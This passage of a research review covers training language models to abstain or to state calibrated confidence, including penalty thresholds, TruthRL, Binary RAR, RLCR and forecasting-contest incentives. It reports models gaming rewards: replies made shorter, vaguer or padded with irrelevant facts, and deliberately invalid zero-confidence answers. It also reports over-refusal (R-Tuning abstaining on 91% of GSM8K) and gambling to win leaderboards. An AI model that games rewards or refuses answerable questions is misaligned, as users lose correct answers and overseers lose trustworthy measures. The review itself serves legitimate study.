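At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model gave fewer than three right answers for every wrong one. A model that judged its chances accurately and answered only when they were above 75% would do better. In all cases but one, the models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. They either overestimated their chances or didn't fully apply the rule, and the scores alone can't show which.

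### Whether models apply the number

Moon tried to separate these explanations, using 12 versions of four small open models and the same wording as Kalai and colleagues. In half of the tests, an extra line told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". On 500 factual questions, the models abstained this often on average:

| Prompt | Stated threshold of 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
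| Scoring rule | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and the extra line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, but changing the threshold made almost no difference. The models abstained just as often under a lenient rule as under a demanding one, so the 91% alone doesn't show that they were obeying the demanding rule.

In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct and asked whether to submit the answer. The model only had to compare that probability with the threshold, but its decisions still barely changed when the threshold did. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did make the comparison, but when they had to estimate the probability themselves, a higher threshold hardly affected how often they abstained.

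*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) and the work of Kumaran and colleagues both found, in Moon's summary, that stated penalties or confidence thresholds only partly changed how often models abstained. Larger models respond more to them, though not reliably. GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested 11 leading models with penalties of up to 100 points, which implies a threshold of 99%.

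A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted its response into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the program released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. But even a program that applies the threshold perfectly can rely on a bad probability estimate. When Moon set up the conversion using TriviaQA's general knowledge questions and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the result at a 75% threshold was worse than never answering.

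### Combining payoffs with other instructions

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that offers 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so a model should answer only if it is more than 70% likely to be right. The prompt also asks the model how confident it is and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess to see whether it had withheld an error or a correct answer.

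With a plain prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of PopQA questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and still gave 81% of those that would have been right. The error rate was still too high for a model that answers only when it has at least a 70% chance of being right, since such a model should be wrong at most 30% of the time. Keeping the same number of GPT-5 mini's most confident answers, ranked by its stated confidence, worked slightly better than I-CALM, but I-CALM worked better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B.

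A further test varied the payoffs. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 lifts the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to more than 99%, but the share of errors that GPT-5 mini withheld stayed at about 48%. Raising the credit for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased that share to 78%, although in theory the two changes work in the same way. With 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 for a correct answer, the model should never have answered, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

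Moon's models, by contrast, hardly responded when the credit for abstaining rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Moon suggests that the two findings are compatible if models respond more to whether abstaining earns a reward than to how large the reward is.

### Rewarding abstention in training

Training can build the penalty into a model's habits, so that it doesn't have to work out the rule each time. *TruthRL* used a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it search results to draw on. They trained another copy with a reward that treated abstentions as errors:

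| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstentions treated as errors | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-level reward halved errors compared with the two-level one and lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. Because the two runs differed in their reward, they are also good evidence that a right-or-wrong reward itself suppresses abstention. On a subset of very hard questions, the model trained with three levels abstained 84.5% of the time, while the two-level model was wrong nearly every time.

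The drop in errors came with a larger loss of right answers when models had to rely on memory. Across four sets of questions without search results, the three-level reward cut the errors of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that gives far more credit for abstaining, called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). A second model compares each reply with relevant web pages. The reply scores 1 if nothing in it contradicts those pages and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scores the same as a correct answer.

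An answer with a 99% chance of being right therefore earns 0.99 on average, while an abstention always earns 1. The confidence threshold for answering is 100%, as it would be if the penalty for an error were infinite. Abstaining on every question would maximize this reward.

The safeguards against refusing every question lie mostly outside the reward. Training also penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour, through a term called the KL penalty, which measures how far its probabilities for each word have shifted. The original model rarely abstained, so refusing everything would incur a large penalty. The researchers also stopped training if the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. GRPO helps too, because if a group contains only correct answers and abstentions, they all earn 1 and the update favours neither. Training therefore makes abstention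 more likely only on questions where some of the model's answers are wrong.

After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Of the answers it still gave, 40.2% were right on PopQA, up from 22.3% before training, and 60.9% were right on GPQA, up from 49.4%. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy was as high as before, so it had not lost any knowledge. But about 60% of its PopQA answers were still wrong, which would never happen if it applied a threshold of 100%. How cautious it became must have depended heavily on the KL penalty and on when training stopped, neither of which represents how bad a mistake is.

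### Refusing too much

A model that declines questions it could have answered also fails its users. *TruthRL* compares its three-level reward with an older method, R-Tuning, which finds the training questions that a model gets wrong in all of 256 attempts and teaches it to reply "I don't know" to them. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before this training. The model trained with the three-level reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

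Simply telling models to say "I don't know" if uncertain can also make them withhold correct answers. When Zong and colleagues gave only this instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of PopQA questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right, while Llama 3 8B answered 0.2% of the questions. Asking models to state their confidence seems to counteract this tendency. When the researchers removed that request from I-CALM, GPT-5 mini's share of answered questions fell from 56% to 25%.

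Even models that abstain only moderately often can abstain on the wrong questions. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had 11 models assess the information they needed before answering multiple-choice questions. They abstained on about 12% of the questions. When they had to answer those same questions, they got only 31% wrong, so most of the abstentions withheld a correct answer. Abstaining at random would have done worse, catching errors about 13% of the time.

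Caution learned in training may also depend on the wording of the prompt. Moon trained a small model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered about 1% of questions. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which told it to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested it without that instruction, it declined none of them. They recommend including the instruction in the text that developers place before every conversation. This is easy to do, but a model that needs the instruction has not learned a general habit of admitting ignorance from the reward.

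### Saying less to avoid mistakes

A model that writes a paragraph can avoid a penalty without abstaining, because a shorter or vaguer paragraph contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Wang and colleagues gave long answers a reward for factual accuracy only if every claim was correct. They describe the resulting brevity as an evasive strategy, although their own figures suggest that its cost varies:

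| Qwen3-4B, average per answer | True claims before | True claims after | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore (biographies) | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| LongFact (varied topics) | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

These approximate figures come from multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were correct. On biographies, which the model had little knowledge of, it dropped mostly false claims. On LongFact, where about 90% of its claims had been correct, it dropped six true claims along with two false ones. Adding a reward for making more claims made the answers longer but less accurate.

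The form of the reward also matters. Chen and colleagues compared Binary RAR with a reward equal to the share of an answer's claims that were supported. A model can raise that share by adding true but irrelevant statements or by staying general, and Qwen3-8B learned to do both. Its score on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the quality of replies, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With Binary RAR it fell only to 53.9, and the average number of correct claims in biographies barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while the total number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6. But with a weaker KL penalty, the model also learned to earn the Binary RAR reward with brief, uninformative replies.

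### What should an error cost?

Every penalty reflects a judgment about how bad a mistake is compared with no answer, and that depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented capacity limit for a lift. In its published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't specify how much better each is than the next.

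A penalty that doesn't match the harm of a mistake can make a model answer too often or too rarely. A model trained with a penalty of 1 point will give an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. If a mistake does 9 points of harm, that answer loses 3 points on average. A model trained with a penalty of 9 will withhold the same answer, and if mistakes are harmless, its user misses out on 0.6 points on average. The first loss is larger, which is a reason to prefer caution where the stakes may be high, but a general chatbot answers far more harmless questions than dangerous ones.

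*TruthRL* also tested different rewards for abstaining, with a correct answer still earning 1 and an error losing 1. Each reward implies a different threshold:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

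The researchers concluded that a reward of 0 strikes the best balance. But they judged the models by right answers minus wrong ones, a measure that also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to users, the model in the last row scores highest, with about 51.6 points per hundred questions against 49.2 for the model in the middle row. So the experiment can't show which reward is best unless we first decide what an abstention is worth.

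A developer could train separate models for different stakes. In Moon's account of *Honesty over Accuracy*, a single model trained to adjust to a stated penalty responded weakly, but models each trained for one penalty did better than an external threshold when penalties were high. Separate models might suit a medical or legal service, where most mistakes are serious. But a general chatbot may get a quiz question and a question about a drug dose in the same conversation, usually with no indication of how serious a mistake would be.

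Leaderboard designers face the same choice. A penalty of 1 sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on every question, which Kalai and colleagues consider better than 0% but not right for every use. They propose testing models across a range of stated penalties instead, though a developer who needs first place may still gamble under any of them. These tests would show whether a model can adapt to the stakes it is given, but not whether it can recognise the stakes for itself. Testing that would require leaving the penalty unstated and basing it on the harm a wrong answer would do, and the test's designers would first have to agree on how to measure that harm.

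## Rewarding honest statements of confidence

To penalize errors, someone must decide in advance how bad a mistake is. Instead, a model can report the probability that its answer is right, and users can decide whether to rely on it. But a model could report 100% every time, so training needs a reward that is highest when the stated probability matches the model's actual confidence.

### Why honesty gives the best score

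Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

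Suppose that an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. Its average Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what the model states. The term before it is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so an honest statement gives the lowest average score. If the chance is 30%, stating 30% gives an average of 0.21, stating 60% gives 0.30 and stating 100% gives 0.70.

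The squaring is essential because without it the model would do best to round every belief to 0% or 100%. If the score were just the size of the gap, stating 30% would give an average of 0.42, while stating 0% would give 0.30.

### Combining confidence with correctness

The Brier score alone is a poor training reward, because a model can get a perfect score by giving a nonsense answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers, and its accuracy fell to zero.

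Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the Brier score from the binary reward:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 100% earns −0.40. An honest model earns p² on average, which rises with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

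RLCR still rewards guessing, but it penalises presenting a guess as knowledge. "I don't know" with zero confidence counts as a wrong answer and earns 0, so any guess that might be right earns more on average if the model states its confidence honestly. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.01 if the model reports 10% confidence and −0.80 if it claims to be certain. Under the binary reward, the same guess earns 0.1 on average.

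The reward is closely related to the penalties and thresholds used for abstaining. A model that states 60% confidence in effect commits to answering under any scoring rule with a threshold below 60% and abstaining under the rest. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging the scores over all thresholds gives a reward that encourages both honesty and effort. RLCR is the case in which the weight on each threshold falls in a straight line from the lowest threshold to zero at 100%. It therefore still depends on a judgment about how harshly to penalize errors, because it gives mild penalties more weight than severe ones.

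### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. The model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence. They used GRPO but left out its division by the standard deviation, a step that can make forecasts too extreme.

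They trained another copy with the binary reward and asked for its confidence only during testing. They also trained a separate classifier, a second model that estimated whether this copy's answers were right. The tests covered HotpotQA and six unfamiliar sets of questions on general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense:

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
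|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, training with the binary reward lowered the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model was right more often, not because it had become less confident. Almost all of its stated confidences there were above 90%. If a model always claims certainty, its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers. This model's share was 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the unfamiliar tasks, matching the calibration errors in the table. On the unfamiliar tasks, its accuracy hardly changed, and its greater certainty increased the error.

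A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. A model that is right 62% of the time could reach zero error by always stating 62% confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer on HotpotQA, the RLCR model assigned the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. The model with the binary reward scored 50% on the same measure, no better than chance.

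Part of RLCR's advantage could come from practice at analysing uncertainty, so the researchers gave the model trained with the binary reward the same instructions to do this. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose only to 0.09. The reward therefore mattered much more than the instructions. The classifier's low error also shows that the binary-reward model's answers contained clues about whether they were right, although its stated confidence didn't reflect them.

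### How consistent the results are

Later experiments support the benefit of RLCR more consistently than the harm of the binary reward. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six unfamiliar sets of questions. The table combines their calibration errors on unfamiliar tasks with those from Damani and colleagues:

| Study | Model | Trained on | Before training | Binary reward | RLCR |
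|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
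| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | Mathematics | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

RLCR reduced the error in every row, usually by about half. The binary reward raised the error substantially in some rows and barely changed it in others. Most of these models were badly overconfident before this training, so the binary reward can't be the only cause of their overconfidence.

RLCR can also reduce accuracy. In Lee and Lee's experiments, accuracy on mathematics was about two percentage points lower with RLCR than with the binary reward for Qwen2.5-7B, and seven points lower for the Llama model. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME24, a small set of competition problems. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the average drop was only about one point.

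Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. Changes that make an overconfident model more accurate also tend to make it more confident, but it needs to become less confident to be calibrated. This doesn't contradict the result that an ideal model under RLCR would be both accurate and honest, because that result doesn't cover how easily training can reach the ideal.

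Their remedy is to reward the answer's words only for correctness and the confidence statement's words only for calibration. Across the five sets, this gave 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Lee and Lee keep a single reward but also make the model state its confidence in its reasoning. They penalise a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and further lowered calibration error on unfamiliar tasks, to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

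### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Small changes to RLCR can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. One such change is to use the logarithmic rule, another proper scoring rule, which gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Suppose a right answer also earns a bonus of 1. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so then scores 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. A model that knowingly gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence scores ln 1, which is 0.

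Doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR causes a similar problem. The table shows the average reward for an honest answer:

| Chance of being right | RLCR | RLCR with double the Brier penalty | Logarithmic rule with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Deliberate failure earns 0 under all three rewards. With the doubled penalty, it therefore earns more on average than an honest attempt when the chance of being right is below 50%. With the logarithmic rule, that threshold is about 65%. A larger bonus lowers the logarithmic rule's threshold but can't bring it to zero, because when an answer is unlikely enough to be right, the average penalty always exceeds the average bonus.

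Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic version on a simple prediction task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic reward, it chose the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% with RLCR. The logarithmic reward caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%.

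Tan and colleagues found the problem on realistic questions too. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and measured its accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with double the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic rule with a bonus of 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

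As the theory predicts, the two faulty rewards did proportionally more damage on harder questions, and the logarithmic rule did the most damage. They did little harm on the original HotpotQA but drove accuracy almost to zero on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems.

Some of these failures were abstentions, in which the model answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The doubled Brier penalty in effect sets a 50% confidence threshold for answering, as a penalty of one point per error would, and a developer might want a model to abstain below that threshold. But the threshold can't fully explain the collapse on DeepMath-103K, because the same model solved 53% of the easy problems there when it trained with the binary reward. The model may have stopped attempting problems before it could learn to solve them, as in the *KARL* experiments.

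### Rewards that lean towards caution

Rewards that all favour honesty can still differ in how they penalise overstated and understated confidence. Under RLCR, overstating or understating confidence by 20 percentage points lowers the reward by 0.04 on average. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward that gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is 70%, stating 90% lowers this reward by about 0.13 on average, while stating 50% lowers it by about 0.05. A model that judged its chances perfectly would still state 70%, but one that sometimes misjudges them would lose less by erring towards lower confidence.

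The researchers ordered eight rewards from most to least tolerant of overconfidence, starting with the binary reward. In most of their tests, the trained models' overconfidence declined in roughly that order. A developer could use a less tolerant reward where overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence. However, it may lower accuracy even if it can't be gamed in theory. With the cautious reward just described, accuracy on the easy problems in DeepMath-103K was 33%, compared with 51% for RLCR.

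### Agents that search or run code

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that some tools can make an agent more overconfident and others less. They compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with versions trained to use a search engine or run code, and measured average confidence on questions that all the compared versions got wrong. Search training raised it from 88% to 95% on NQ, a set of factual questions, while code training lowered it from 97% to 87% on AIME24, a set of math problems.

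The researchers suggest that this is because a search nearly always returns something, even if it is irrelevant, and the agent treats finding a document as confirmation. Code, by contrast, can fail with an error message that warns the agent.

They then trained search agents with several rewards. RLCR worked badly for the smallest model:

| Reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Accuracy, NQ | Calibration error, NQ | Accuracy, SimpleQA Verified | Calibration error, SimpleQA Verified |
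|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| RLCR with a third of the Brier penalty | 44.5% | 0.307 | 35.8% | 0.203 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |

With RLCR, the agent failed far more often but reported its failures accurately. Xuan and colleagues blame the failures on an overlap in the rewards. Under RLCR, a right answer with zero confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence, so an agent that expects to fail has almost no reason to try. Raising the chance of a right answer from zero to 10% adds only 0.01 to an honest agent's average reward.

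Their margin-separated reward gives at least 1 for every right answer and at most 0 for every wrong one, with the exact amount depending on the agent's stated confidence. If the confidence adjustments have equal weight and the same size as in RLCR, an honest agent with a chance p of being right receives p + p² on average. Raising that chance from zero to 10% then adds 0.11. This gives the agent a much stronger reason to attempt hard questions, but also a stronger incentive to answer when it knows little. The resulting agent was much more accurate than the one trained with RLCR, but its calibration error on NQ was more than three times as high.

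### Predicting failure on long tasks

An agent working on a long task could warn its user early if it expects to fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to state at every step how likely they were to complete the whole task. The reward depended on how each estimate compared with the eventual outcome. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the agent, and the main live tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

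Four versions of the reward cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without lowering the agent's success rate on the tasks. But much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have had a calibration error close to zero.

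The agent also became somewhat better at telling promising tasks from hopeless ones. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training. Even at the first step, before it had seen the result of any action, the agent was better at recognising which tasks it would fail. It did not become clearly better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, except in the first few steps on TextWorld, a set of text-based games.

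This kind of training could help a user decide which tasks to hand to a person, but it is less useful for deciding whether to stop an attempt that has started to go wrong.

### A number doesn't withhold an answer

A model that states 20% confidence in an answer still gives that answer. A program could hide every answer below a chosen confidence threshold, as in Moon's experiments. But if a product displays only the answer without the number, users may see the same confident sentence as before, because RLCR rewards the number and doesn't check whether the wording of the answer agrees with it.

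A model that is honest about its confidence in one form may not be in another. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model faced situations in which it should have been uncertain. It expressed certainty in 80% of cases when it had to give a number, 27% when it could abstain and 14% when it described its confidence in words. Training a model to give honest numbers could therefore fix the largest of these errors without changing how it describes its confidence in words.

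Readers may also ignore the number or give it too little weight. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and longer explanations made them more confident whether or not the answers were right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that researchers should measure both what people do with a model's answers and how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. An experiment on RLCR could show people the same answers with and without the numbers, and count how often they relied on wrong answers in each case.

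### Confidence in deployed models

The experiments with confidence rewards described here used models with at most 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Tests of how well those commercial models' confidence matches their accuracy have given mixed results. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy and that Claude Fable 5 was slightly underconfident. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Those answers had an average confidence of about 98%, but only 81% to 83% of them were right.

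The gap was much larger on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, it estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average, but it settled nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time.

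The model probably looked more overconfident because it chose its own problems, and it would tend to pick ones that were harder than it thought. Its confidence was still informative, since it settled four of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance and only five of the other 70.

Calibration varies widely among other developers' models. In an authorship test, *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that Claude models understated their confidence, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average but was right 5% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models weren't always better calibrated. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of rewarding honest statements of confidence.

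One commercial product, Jev, comes closer. It makes decisions such as how to label a piece of text and returns a probability for each option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) reports that its developer, TypeSafe, trains it with what the company calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, but has not published the details. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), Jev had a median calibration error of 0.157, lower than 16 of 19 language models. Three Claude models did better, with errors between 0.066 and 0.075. Without a version of Jev trained on a right-or-wrong reward to compare it with, outsiders can't tell how much its confidence training helped.

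## Changing how contests are won

Penalties for errors and rewards for honest confidence both make admitting ignorance the best way to get a high average score. But a developer who gains only from first place may still prefer to gamble on guesses.

### Three points behind with 20 questions left

Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero. A model trails the leader by 3 points with 20 questions left, and the leader's score is final. On each remaining question, the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. That is below the 50% threshold that the penalty sets, so a model that wanted a high score would abstain on all 20. It would then certainly lose. The alternatives look like this:

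| What the model does | Average change in score | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on all 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Guesses on all 20, each guess independent | −4 | 6% |
| Guesses on all 20, all right or all wrong together | −4 | 40% |
| Guesses on four, all right or all wrong together | −0.8 | 40% |

If the guesses are independent, the model needs at least 12 right out of 20, which rarely happens when the expected number is eight. But if the questions all depend on one fact the model has to guess, such as which version of a tax law is in force, the guesses can be all right or all wrong together. One lucky guess about that fact is then enough to put the model ahead, even with only four linked questions.

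A larger penalty discourages only independent guessing. If an error loses 3 points, a model that guesses independently does best by answering just four questions, and it wins less than 3% of the time. A model that links its guesses still wins 40% of the time, whatever the penalty, because losing by 60 points is no worse for this developer than losing by 3.

A longer test also deters guessing only when the guesses are independent. If the model were 30 points behind with 200 questions left, it would win less than once in a million attempts by guessing independently, but 40% of the time if its guesses were all right or all wrong together. An untried training method is closer to the second case.

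### Forecasters who compete for one prize

Forecasting competitions provide the closest human evidence. Participants state the probabilities of future events, and the organiser scores them with a proper scoring rule, usually the Brier score. If the organiser paid everyone according to their score, participants would earn the most on average by stating the probabilities they actually believe. Most competitions instead reward only the top few participants.

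*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score. It finds that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a simple case. One forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and her rival thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the rival scores better whenever the event happens, so the first forecaster wins only if it doesn't, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate. Her average Brier score gets slightly worse, from 0.16 to 0.18, but the prize depends only on who scores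 better in the contest.

Some winners do reason this way. Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. As Witkowski and colleagues recount, the 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

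Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to estimate how much forecasters can gain by distorting their forecasts. In a tournament of five questions with 30 other participants, a forecaster who knew the true distribution behind every question and reported it honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two to 17.3%.

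They also simulated a tournament of ten yes-or-no questions in which some skilled forecasters picked the question where their forecast was closest to 50% and changed that forecast at random to 0% or 100%. These forecasters reached the top five more often than any other group. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached it least often, even less often than a group with little skill. These results show what would help forecasters place well in such contests, but not how many people actually distort their forecasts.

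### Whether more questions restore honesty

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that this problem can persist however many questions a contest has. Organisers often assume that enough questions will remove it because luck averages out. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, the gain from distorting a single forecast did shrink considerably after about ten questions.

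In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and her rivals, who know nothing, always say 50%. Suppose each event has a 90% chance of going the way she expects. If she honestly says 90%, her total Brier score beats her rivals' as long as fewer than 30% of the events go against her. If she says 70%, she stays ahead until 40% do. Her expected average score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13, but that is still well ahead of her rivals' 0.25, and she is less likely to lose to them. A leader therefore has reason to understate her confidence, just as a forecaster who is behind has reason to overstate it.

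The distortion is large but gains her very little. With 32 events and rivals who always say 50%, hedging raises her chance of winning from about 99.92% to more than 99.99%. Even a small reward for honesty could outweigh that gain.

Monroe and colleagues also showed that two competing forecasters stay roughly honest if each is unsure how the other will do and thinks their own chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%. In such a close contest, every extra point adds about the same amount to the chance of winning, so the best way to win is to aim for the highest average score. The proven limit on how far either forecaster will stray from the truth shrinks slowly as the number of questions grows, and halving it takes about 16 times as many questions.

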